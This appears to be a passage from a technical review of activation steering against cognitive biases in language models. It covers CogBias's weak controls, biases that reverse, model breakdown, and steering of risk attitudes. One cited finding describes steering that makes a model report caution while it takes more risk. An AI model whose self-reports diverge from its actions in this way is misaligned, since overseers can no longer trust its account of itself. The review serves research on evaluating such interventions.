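Unsteered Qwen scored 1.5% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and steering raised this by 21 points on average. Huang and colleagues attribute such low baselines to problems with the prompts or the scoring, and advise caution about changes from them. Steering probably changed the format of Qwen's answers rather than improving its reasoning. The BBH gain also reduces Qwen's mean loss across the four vectors, which is 7.8 points with BBH included and 9.0 without it.

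### How a broken model can look unbiased

In the judgement family, a response counts as biased if the cue changes the model's answer. A model so damaged that it answers "50%" to everything therefore scores zero for bias, as it would on the anchoring index.

The score also can't show overcorrection, because it only counts biased answers. If a cue raises the model's estimate by 20 points before steering and lowers it by 20 afterwards, the response counts as biased both times.

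The scores for the other families have similar weaknesses. A model that always names the same AI system, regardless of the order in which the two are listed, shows no order bias. In the social family, the right answer to an ambiguous question is "can't be determined", so a model that always gives this answer scores perfectly on those questions.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), which uses the same social dataset, suggests that this is a practical problem. One steering setup lowered a bias score for ambiguous questions in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average, but the model also answered fewer questions in every category. A second score, for questions with a definite answer, fell in only eight categories, by 0.020 on average. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model declining to answer.

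Before the main search in *CogBias*, the researchers tried steering strengths from −10 to +10 at eight layers. For every family in both models, they found a setting that brought the bias score to exactly zero. They also asked the models ten easy questions, such as the capital of France and the sum of 2 and 2. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at α = 0.5, and to zero at α = 1.0 and above. Eliminating the bias took much stronger steering than that, so some of the models with bias scores of zero probably couldn't answer simple questions.

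The response family's result looks suspicious for another reason. Llama's bias score there started at 0.73, close to the 77% of questions on which it picked the first option with ordinary prompts. If the score is the share of first-option answers, a model with no position preference should score about 0.37, the rate expected by chance. A score of zero would then mean that Llama never chose the first option or had stopped giving usable answers.

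Without ability tests at the headline strengths, there is no way to know how much of Llama's improvement came from this collapse. Llama's headline strengths are all above 1.0, where accuracy on the easy questions was zero. But the paper does not specify which model or layer those accuracy figures describe, and Qwen kept much of its ability on the 25 tests at α = 2.2. The account of the early experiment is also inconsistent. According to the text, Qwen needed a strength of no more than 1.0 to eliminate the bias, but the results table gives 7 or 8.

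Recording accuracy alongside bias would help distinguish a less biased model from a broken one. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* also steers against cognitive biases, using 470 test items in 11 categories. It separates correct answers, the tempting wrong answers that a bias would produce, and all other answers. If steering broke the model, tempting answers might become rarer, but the "other" category would grow and correct answers would not become more common.

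### Random vectors lowered the scores too

To check whether the direction of the vectors mattered, Huang and colleagues generated 100 random vectors of the same length as the learned ones. They subtracted each at α = 1.5 and measured the change in bias score on 50 samples per family.

| Family | Model | Change with learned vector | Mean change with random vectors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
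| Judgement | Llama | −0.121 | −0.111 | 0.628 |
| Judgement | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.123 | 0.870 |
| Information processing | Llama | −0.116 | −0.087 | 0.187 |
| Information processing | Qwen | −0.117 | −0.100 | 0.451 |
| Social | Llama | −0.118 | −0.100 | 0.370 |
| Social | Qwen | −0.119 | −0.114 | 0.837 |
| Response | Llama | −0.130 | −0.145 | 0.508 |
| Response | Qwen | −0.120 | −0.122 | 0.942 |

On average, the learned vectors lowered the score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113, about 94% as much. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

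Vectors perpendicular to the learned ones gave the same result, with no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. This check is not fully independent of the one with random vectors, because random vectors are already almost perpendicular to the learned ones.

The researchers also tested each family's vector on the other three families. Vectors lowered the score by 0.14 on their own family and by 0.13 on the others, again not a significant difference (p = 0.61). So a vector built from advice about past cases worked about as well against a preference for first-listed options as a vector built from advice about order.

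Huang and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first, general perturbation, is that any sufficiently large push disrupts the model's activations and lowers the bias score, whatever its direction. The second is that the learned vectors capture something about bias. As evidence, they cite the vectors' 1.6% overall advantage over the controls (2.4% in Llama and 0.8% in Qwen). They call this advantage "systematic and unidirectional" and say that the individual tests lacked the statistical power to detect it.

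Random vectors did better than learned ones in three of the eight comparisons in the CogBias table. If the two kinds were equally good, the learned vectors would still win at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. The point about statistical power is fair, because with 50 samples and a bias score near 0.5, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Even if the learned vectors' advantage is real, it accounts for only a small part of the reduction in bias.

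The learned vectors in Llama and Qwen were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, yet the two models' bias scores fell along similar curves as α increased (r = 0.62). The researchers suggest that the models organise biases in a similar way. But general perturbation also explains the similar curves. If steering in any direction lowers the score, and stronger steering lowers it more, the curves would resemble each other even if the vectors had nothing to do with bias.

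A random vector could lower the bias score through normalisation, since a long enough vector in any direction weakens the influence of the bias cue. The model would then also become less sensitive to the prompt in general.

Random vectors don't usually work this well in other steering research. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared learned behaviour vectors with random ones of equal length and found average effects of 0.124 for the learned vectors and 0.001 for the random ones. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, a random direction left the bias score for questions about age unchanged to three decimal places. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that a vector for one bias had some effect on others, but each bias's own vector always worked best. So steering vectors can be specific to a behaviour or a bias, and those in *CogBias*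 may be poor ones. Steering at α = 1.5 may also have been strong enough to disrupt the models in a way that improved their bias scores.

The case for learned vectors is strongest at the low strengths where the researchers ran no random controls. Qwen's social and response vectors lowered the bias score by 0.143 and 0.151 at α = 0.1. A random vector at that strength might have had no effect, which would mean that the direction matters. But the same two vectors lowered the score by only 0.119 and 0.120 in the control experiment at α = 1.5, even though the paper reports that bias fell steadily as steering strength increased. The control experiment may have used a different layer, or its smaller samples may have made the estimates unreliable.

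### Asking the models to be less biased

Huang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of adding a debiasing instruction to the prompt, without any steering. For judgement questions, they told the model to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and consider all the options fairly. They tested this on Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini.

The effect on accuracy varied greatly between biases. Accuracy here means the share of answers that match the model's answer to the same question without the bias cue. These are the five largest improvements and five largest declines among the 30 judgement biases, averaged over the three models.

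| Improved | Change (points) | Worsened | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | +7.7 | Hyperbolic discounting | −21.0 |
| In-group bias | +7.0 | Disposition effect | −19.6 |
| Framing effect | +6.6 | Mental accounting | −16.6 |
| Risk compensation | +5.8 | Halo effect | −13.4 |
| Fundamental attribution error | +4.5 | Negativity bias | −11.6 |

Framing improved only from 17.7% to 24.3%, so about three-quarters of the answers still failed to match. Anchoring appears in neither list, so its change was between −11.6 and +4.5 points. Accuracy over the whole judgement family fell by 4.4 points.

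The worst result was for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, where accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with useful rules of thumb in financial and time-related decisions. The drop could also come from how accuracy was measured. In the example prompts, the instruction appears only alongside the bias cue, so the comparison answer seems to come from a prompt without it. If the instruction made a model more cautious in general, its answers would stop matching the comparison answers even if the cue had lost its influence.

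The instructions did better outside the judgement family. They raised accuracy by 5.9 points on social questions and barely changed it on information-processing questions, where it fell by 1.1 points. The biggest gain was in the response family, where a measure of how little the answers depend on position rose by 40.5 points.

Part of that gain may come from how the researchers built the prompts. In their example, the original question about living standards lists "get better" first, while the debiased version lists it last. If "get better" is the most popular answer, the model will choose the first option less often after the change, even if it ignores the instruction.

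The paper recommends prompts for social and response biases, and steering with careful monitoring for judgement and information-processing biases. The first recommendation is reasonable because a prompt is easy to add and remove. The second has less support because, for those two families, the learned vectors did not clearly outperform random ones and Qwen lost a great deal of ability.

### What two models can show

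Llama and Qwen had very different results, but the experiment can't show which is more typical or why they differed. A regression in the paper estimates that Qwen lost 7.7 points more than Llama across the ability tests. However, the researchers steered Llama at a strength of 0.1 throughout, while they used strengths of 1.8 and 2.2 for two of Qwen's four vectors. Qwen may have lost more because it is more fragile or because it was steered more strongly.

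*CogBias* tested two ordinary instruction-tuned models and left reasoning models to future work. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained to reason step by step and found that steering with a fixed vector carried over poorly to the reasoning version. Results from one model may therefore not hold for another, even when the two share an architecture.

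The Qwen case alone shows that a vector meant to reduce judgement biases can badly damage a model's other abilities. Showing that such a vector works would require the learned vector to outperform random ones at the same layer and strength, in a model that can still pass the ability tests, with separate signed results for anchoring and framing.

Huang and colleagues tested their vectors on question templates they had not used to build them, and found a difference of at most 0.22 points. The vectors are therefore unlikely to have merely fitted particular templates, but the new templates came from the same datasets and used the same scoring. Random vectors, which are not fitted to any template, would probably pass this test too.

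## Biases that are reversed before or after steering

Steering against a human-like bias makes sense only if the model has that bias. If the model's answers already shift in the opposite direction to people's, steering makes this reversed bias larger. Recent tests suggest this is a real risk for framing, where some models seem to be reversed before any steering. The risk looks smaller for anchoring.

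### Unsteered models that lean the other way

In October 2026, Kraishan reported tests of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on 30 vignettes about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each vignette had a control version and a version with the bias cue, and the models chose an answer from 7 or 11 ordered options. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version in every setting, which took 12,350 calls.

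As before, the signed score is positive when the cue shifts the model's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's answers. On an 11-option scale, a score of +0.1 means a shift of one option in that direction.

| Bias | Mean signed score | 95% interval | Corrected p-value | Models with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 0.037 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 | 7 of 7 |
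| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0.256 | 7 of 7 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 | 7 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 0.256 | 6 of 7 |

Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing ran the other way by about twice as much, or 3.4 options on an 11-option scale.

Suppose a steering vector lowered every signed score by 0.2. Anchoring would almost disappear, going from 0.16 to −0.04, while the reversed framing bias would grow from −0.34 to −0.54. An evaluation that counted only human-like answers as biased would detect no framing bias before or after steering, so the intervention would look like a success. Huang and colleagues used one vector per model for the whole family of judgement biases. Their score, the fraction of answers that were biased, could not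 have shown one bias shrinking while another grew in the reverse direction.

Kraishan's test for each bias has just five observations, one per vignette, and only anchoring and framing pass it. All seven models answered the same five vignettes, so one oddly worded vignette could move them all the same way. A mistake about which direction counts as human for those vignettes, which Kraishan took from the benchmark, could do the same. This weakens Kraishan's argument that an unlucky choice of vignettes could not by itself produce the same sign in all seven models.

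Other tests of framing have found the opposite sign. All six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed framing gaps of 27 to 79 percentage points in the human direction. Their models were different from Kraishan's, and they used a choice between two options instead of a graded scale. Either difference could affect the sign, so there is no general answer to whether language models respond to framing as people do. Anyone planning to steer against framing should first measure its sign in the model they want to steer, on the kind of problem the model will be used for.

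A negative score is also not always a mistake. Kraishan suggests that a risk-neutral decision-maker would produce the same result on the choices that test loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains). If a consistent decision-maker would score well below zero, the two versions of those vignettes are not really equivalent, and zero is the wrong target for a correction.

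Kraishan tentatively suggests that the biases are reversed because training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality, which would be overcorrection before any steering. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because the study compares finished models rather than stages of training. With longer reasoning, scores in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction rather than back towards zero, by 0.006 and 0.010 respectively for each doubling of reasoning tokens.

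### How editing one scenario reversed the framing effect

The direction of a bias can also differ between two versions of the same problem in a single model. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. They gave it a classic framing problem and an edited version, each with gain and loss wording and with the options in both orders.

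Jev's choices show almost no framing effect. In the classic problem, it chose the certain option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 97% of runs with loss wording. In the edited problem, it chose the certain option every time.

Loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34.3 percentage points in the classic problem, as it would in people, but lowered it by 10.7 points in the edited problem. Both results held in both option orders, so a preference for the first or last option does not explain them.

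Jev also returns a confidence figure, which for two options is twice the larger probability minus 1. Converting the reported averages back to probabilities suggests that loss wording raised the probability of the risky option from about 5% to 40% in the classic problem and lowered it from about 31% to 21% in the edited one. In log-odds, these changes are about +2.5 and −0.5.

This result comes from one edited scenario in one unusual model, and the experiment does not isolate which part of the edit mattered. It is still a warning for anyone who builds a vector from the classic problem. Steering that makes the risky option less likely under loss wording would shrink the framing effect in that problem but enlarge the reversed effect in the edited version, and anyone who looked only at Jev's choices would not notice.

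Anchoring was again in the human direction, but small. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice and then asked it for a sentence in a shoplifting case. The average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. In the human experiment they adapted, the averages were 5.28 and 7.81 months. Jev's effect reversed at the low end of the range, where sentences fell slightly as the sum rose from 2 to 4.

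### Reversal, rebound and breakdown

As the steering strength α rises, a bias can reverse, so that the cue moves answers the opposite way. It can also rebound, shrinking at moderate strength and then growing again in its original direction. Or the model can break down and stop giving usable answers. The bias score then falls because the cue no longer affects anything. The figures below are invented.

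| α | Signed score, reversal | Signed score, rebound | Unsigned score, reversal or rebound | Signed score, breakdown | Usable answers, breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 100% |
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 95% |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 40% |
| 3 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 5% |

An unsigned bias score gives the same curve whether the bias reverses or returns in its original direction. A signed score distinguishes the two, but breakdown at α = 2 still looks like a perfect correction unless the evaluation also counts usable answers.

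The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If steering has reversed a bias, some lower strength would have brought it close to zero. A rebound also calls for a lower strength, but the best one may leave much of the bias in place. If the model breaks down before the bias has shrunk, no strength of that vector will help.

None of the studies reviewed here shows a steering vector reversing anchoring or gain-loss framing itself. This is weak evidence that such reversals do not happen, because few experiments could have detected one. Most report the share of biased answers, which cannot fall below zero. They do show how much a bias responds to steering strength and how that response can go wrong.

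### How far steering moved biased answers

In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar trained a linear classifier to detect biased prompts from the activations and used its direction as the steering vector. They then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the tempting wrong answer, or lure, on three categories of bias where the models they tested were vulnerable. The rate fell steadily from 69% at α = −5, which pushes towards the bias, to 31% at α = +5. None of the outputs was incoherent, so breakdown does not explain the fall.

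The same procedure barely worked on a model with the same architecture that was trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its lure rate varied by only 5 percentage points across the whole range of strengths, with no consistent trend, even though a classifier could still detect the bias in the model's activations. A strength that suits one model may therefore do nothing useful in a closely related one, and raising it until something changes risks the damage seen in *CogBias*.

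Some models show almost no bias to correct. On the full set of 470 items, the unsteered reasoning version of OLMo-32B gave the lure answer 0.4% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary version. Steering the reasoning version against these lures could hardly improve its score and could still do harm.

Liu and Sreedhar analyse the other wrong answers alongside accuracy, because a model can give fewer lure answers without giving more correct ones. Suppose 15% of a city's taxis are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a particular taxi was blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%. The lure is 80%, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. A model pushed too far the other way might answer 15%, which ignores the witness. This overcorrected answer would look like an improvement if only lures were counted, because it would appear only among the other wrong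 answers.

Gupta and colleagues set a stricter standard in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026). They studied multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user who says "I think the answer is C" or a fake earlier turn in which the model chose C. These cues resemble anchors, but they point to an option rather than a number. For each type of cue, the steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations when it followed the cue and when it did not.

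They then tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 8. For each model, they chose the strength that corrected the most cue-induced errors while keeping at least 90% of the answers that were already right. The last column in the table is a rough calculation from their figures, assuming the average rates apply to all the questions.

| Model | Chosen α | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Approximate net gain on cued questions (points) |
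|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 20.1% | 94.8% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25 | 15.7% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 14.6% | 97.7% | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 13.2% | 90.4% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 7.4% | 96.4% | 1.6 |

Unlike in *CogBias*, the steering direction clearly mattered. A random vector at the same strength corrected fewer than 5% of the errors in every model. But the net gains were modest. In Qwen, steering corrected about 740 errors but introduced about 620 new ones.

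Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no cue, to between 94% and 98% on the plain versions of questions that the unsteered models had answered correctly. By the same rough calculation, steering Llama, Mistral or Qwen would lower overall accuracy unless more than half of the prompts contained a misleading cue.

Stronger steering corrected more errors in Llama. At α = 0.5, vectors corrected 29% of the errors caused by their own type of cue. This strength was tested but not selected for Llama, so it must have lost more than 10% of the correct answers. Steering this model therefore does too much damage well before it removes the bias.

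The experiment could not detect overcorrection, because Gupta and colleagues left out every question where the user suggested the right answer. A model that rejected every suggestion would have done well on the remaining questions. Adding the excluded questions back would show whether the steered model ignores the user's suggestion or avoids it.

Their results also suggest that one vector will not handle every kind of anchor. The vector for a user's suggestion and the vector for a fake earlier answer differed in every model. In Llama they pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.25, so subtracting one adds a little of the other. This may not make the other bias worse, since a vector's effect depends on how later layers use it. On average, vectors built for other cues still corrected 22% of Llama's errors at α = 0.5. But a vector tested on only one kind of cue may push the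 wrong way on another.

### Tipping points and rebounds

A small change in steering strength (α) can flip an answer when the model is close to undecided. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) looked for these flips by increasing α in small steps and tracking the difference between two answers' scores. They used GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and a vector for giving reassurance. When they added the vector at layer 3 and read the scores at layer 6, the preferred answer changed near α = 0. Random and perpendicular vectors had almost no effect.

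Crossing this tipping point is different from reversing a bias. The model is evenly split between two answers when the score difference is zero, but its bias is zero only when a cue makes no difference to its answer. In the framing examples with a constant shift, steering could move a model across the 50% line under both wordings without changing which wording has the higher rate. Tipping points do explain why a coarse sweep of steering strengths can mislead. If most test items are near the line, the choices may change abruptly between neighbouring strengths even though the underlying scores change smoothly.

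Another possibility is that the vector captured a preference for the letter A rather than for reassurance. In the prompt format that Ismail and colleagues describe, the reassuring answer is always option A and the other is always option B. The vector is the difference between activations after "I choose (A" and "I choose (B", and the test measures the preference for A over B, so a vector that only favoured the letter A would produce the same curve. Swapping the letters on half of the items would show which preference the vector captured.

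In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui steered models away from reading too much into what users had written. Framing here means the context of a message, such as a patient record or a request for guidance, rather than gains and losses. Moderate steering made the behaviour less common in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without a large increase in weak or disengaged responses. At higher strengths, the behaviour partly returned in several models.

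The test used five steering strengths between 0 and 2 and 50 prompts per model, so a rebound of 6 percentage points would be three responses. It also measured the overall rate of over-interpretation, not how that rate differed between contexts. Even a steady fall could mean that the model had become more restrained everywhere while remaining just as sensitive to context.

A study of personality traits rather than biases helps distinguish the three patterns. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and had the steered model play economic games. Adding the altruism vector at a strength of 3 raised the average amount the model gave away out of $100 from $15 to $55. Subtracting the vector made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but stronger subtraction produced a rebound, with offers rising again.

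Increasing the strength of the forgiveness vector made the model's choices less forgiving in some games, even though another language model rated its responses as more forgiving. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. This reversal in behaviour resembles the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found. It was not an overcorrection, because no lower strength had made the choices more forgiving.

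At the most extreme steering strengths, the model's stated reasons no longer matched its decisions, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang kept most of their analysis to strengths between −3 and 3 to avoid this breakdown.

Differences between a model's explanations and its choices also matter for debiasing. A model steered against anchoring could generate an explanation that it disregarded the anchor and still give an estimate that moves with it. Researchers should therefore score the estimates rather than the explanations when they test whether steering worked.

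### Choosing the direction of the push for each prompt

If one fixed steering intervention helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the intervention could instead be chosen for each prompt, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as a next step for their method. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries this on a related bias, in which a model judges an argument's logical validity by how plausible its content is. For example, a model may accept an invalid argument about apples because its conclusion is true.

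They measured the content effect as the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. The steering vector was the model's average activation when it answered correctly minus its average activation when it answered wrongly.

Adding this vector at a fixed strength reduced the content effect in six of eight models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The best strength was negative in two of the six, although the vector was supposed to point towards correct answers. This seems to be because the vector mostly controlled how readily the models answered "valid". Negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive ones improved it on invalid arguments. Steering at a fixed strength can therefore correct a model that answers "valid" too often or too rarely,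 but it does little for one that misjudges both valid and invalid arguments.

Selecting the steering strength by the ratio of accuracy to content effect also led to a setting that reduced accuracy. With examples in the prompt, the selected setting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 41% to 31%. The ratio still rose slightly, from 2.00 to 2.07, because the content effect fell proportionally more than accuracy did.

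Valentino and colleagues' conditional method, K-CAST, changes the sign of the push from prompt to prompt. It works as follows.

1. Run the model on a set of training arguments, and store the activations with a label for whether each argument is valid.
2. For a new argument, find the stored activations that are most similar to its own.
3. Take a majority vote of their labels.
4. Subtract the steering vector if the vote is "valid", and add it if the vote is "invalid".

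An older conditional method, CAST, compares the new activation with one average for each label instead of with individual examples. The researchers tried both methods on the two models that a fixed push had not improved.

| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
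| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The improvement in Llama is large, and no fixed strength came close to it, but it is not clear that steering caused it. The vote is already a guess at whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer. Pushing the model towards the matching answer will therefore raise its accuracy when the vote is right and make a mistake more likely when the vote is wrong. Comparing K-CAST with the vote alone would show how much the steering adds.

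The reported side effects vary by model and task. On Gemma 2 9B, steering cut the content effect from 8.5 to 1.9 and lowered accuracy on the original task by less than 2 points. But accuracy fell by 10 points on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, and by 6.4 points on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model recognizes when formal logic and common knowledge lead to different conclusions. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, rose by 8.6% in English and 12.3% in Chinese. The side effects were much smaller on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both models improved on ProntoQA.

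All of these side effects come from steering with a fixed strength. They do not show that K-CAST is safer, and there is reason to doubt that it would be, because it pushes every prompt in one direction or the other, even a request for a recipe. The original version of CAST steers a prompt only if its activations resemble a chosen pattern, which protects unrelated tasks better. K-CAST's push also has a fixed size, so it could still overshoot on a prompt where the bias is weak.

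Applying the idea to anchoring would be harder. The method would have to detect that the number is irrelevant and determine whether it lies above or below the answer the model would have given without it. A system could find that answer by removing the number and asking the question again, but steering would then be unnecessary.

Gain and loss wording is fairly easy to recognise, but recognising it may not be enough to decide which way to steer against framing. In a model that behaved like Jev, subtracting 2.5 from the log-odds of the risky option under loss wording would close the framing gap in the classic problem but widen the reversed gap in the edited problem from −0.5 to −3.0.

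## Steering experiments on risk attitudes

An edit that closes the framing gap could also change how much risk a model takes on unframed questions. None of the studies described here tested this by steering a model against gain-loss framing and then offering it unframed gambles. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that steered risk-taking itself, and from two that steered along directions related to gains and losses. Vectors built from a model's choices could change its risk-taking, but vectors built from wording usually could not. A vector built from choices to remove a framing effect is therefore likely to change the model's risk attitude too.

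### Vectors built from choices and from words

Zhu and colleagues showed that steering can change how often Gemma-2-9B gambles, and that the effect depends heavily on how the steering vector is built. For one vector, they gave the model 3,000 choices between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. The gamble it picked stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. Gambles that the model prefers appear more often in this sequence, so the frequencies show its preferences. For another vector, they asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble. In both cases, they then recorded its activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was, fitted a regression to predict the preferences from the activations, and used the regression weights as the steering vector.

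They compared these with a much simpler vector, the average activation for words such as "danger" and "gamble" minus the average for words such as "safety" and "prudence".

The test used four choices:

| | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 80% chance of $4,000, or $3,000 for certain | 5% chance of $100, or $5 for certain |
| Losses | 80% chance of losing $4,000, or losing $3,000 for certain | 5% chance of losing $100, or losing $5 for certain |

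Adding either preference-based vector made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The word-contrast vector had little effect, despite being the same length. These choices cannot show a framing gap because the gains and losses are different outcomes rather than two descriptions of the same one.

It is less certain that the successful vectors represent risk attitude. A gamble with a 95% chance of $100 appeals to both cautious and reckless players, so a vector fitted to these preferences may partly capture how attractive a gamble looks. As in *CBMAS*, a preference for the letter A could also explain the result, because the gamble is option A in the example prompt. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer by its effect on the same four choices, which probably exaggerates the effect.

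Besides changing choices about money, the vectors changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, from bungee jumping to passing off someone else's work as one's own. With the vector from the 3,000 choices pushing towards risk, the model described stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other kinds of theft. With the same vector subtracted, it called the theft unethical. The vector was derived from small gambles but altered a moral judgement, a side effect that a test of gambling alone would miss. However, this vector worked best at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, and the text came from steering the final layer. The results therefore don't show that a single edit would change choices, ratings and text together.

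Zhu and colleagues' word lists put "loss" among the risk words and "gain" among the safety words, so a framing vector made from gain and loss vocabulary could also include risk.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, ran a broader comparison, testing nine ways of building a vector on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The models played two standard risk games. In one, each card turned over adds to the winnings until a losing card appears. In the other, each pump of a balloon raises the reward but may burst the balloon. The models also answered questionnaires about their personality and willingness to take risks. The researchers counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the effects of random vectors.

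| What the vector came from | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |

Vectors derived from descriptions changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played, while vectors derived from the models' own choices changed how they played but not what they reported. This is consistent with the Gemma result, in which preferences produced a useful vector but a list of words did not.

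The vectors built from instructions seem to be an exception, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these and other surface cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect remained.

The researchers found that a vector built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so checking a framing correction with a single gambling task could miss a large change elsewhere. They also combined two vectors to push reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions, which worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model. A steered model could therefore describe itself as careful while taking more risk than before, so asking it how cautious it is would not replace testing how it gambles.

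### Steering a single feature for caution

Another way to find a direction is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each entry in the list, called a feature, tends to respond to one concept and has its own direction in the original activations. Strengthening a feature means adding α times its direction to the activations, which is the same edit as adding a steering vector.

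Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, searched the 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B for one related to risk aversion and picked one publicly labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts". They asked the model to choose between an S&P 500 index fund and US Treasury bonds. As they strengthened the feature, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. Telling the model in the prompt to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse also moved it towards Treasuries, but in abrupt jumps.

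The experiments also included two questions to check for side effects, on which risk aversion should make no difference. One offered a choice between a project worth $12 million and a project worth $7 million, with exactly the same risk. The other asked what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise. Steering left both answers correct at every strength tested. Prompting could make both answers wrong. When the prompt asked for enough risk aversion, the model chose the $7 million project.

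This is the most encouraging evidence that steering can change a model's risk-taking without damaging its other judgements, but it is still thin. Both questions are easy, so the model could have become much less confident without changing either answer. The prompt about shares and bonds gives no odds and describes the shares as having potentially higher returns, so the model's choice can't separate risk aversion from a general preference for caution. The experiment also raised risk aversion on purpose, so it doesn't show whether a vector aimed at framing would leave risk aversion unchanged.

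Chen and colleagues attribute the prompting errors to changes in unrelated concepts. When they told the model to be 100% more risk-averse in the choice between shares and bonds, the largest unintended change was about half the size of the change in the risk-aversion features. The comparison with steering is a little unfair because adding one feature's direction at one layer should, by design, leave most of that layer's other features unchanged. Any spread to other features would appear in later layers.

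A lottery with explicit payoffs gives a cleaner measure of risk attitudes. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B either 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of n tokens, with n between 10 and 180. The gamble has a higher expected value than the sure amount only when n is above 100. They tried to make the model take more risks with prompts and with two kinds of steering, strengthening a feature and adding a direction from a linear classifier. Across this and three other tasks, both kinds of steering usually did better than a simple instruction to adopt a persona, but their advantage was smaller over prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The same lottery could test whether steering a model against framing effects also changes its risk attitudes, although Fan and colleagues did not use it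 for that.

### Fear, anger and the value of a gamble

Gain and loss wording may also affect a model's choices through something like emotion. If a "loss" direction overlaps with one for fear, subtracting the loss direction could make the model more willing to take risks, even when the prompt doesn't mention a loss.

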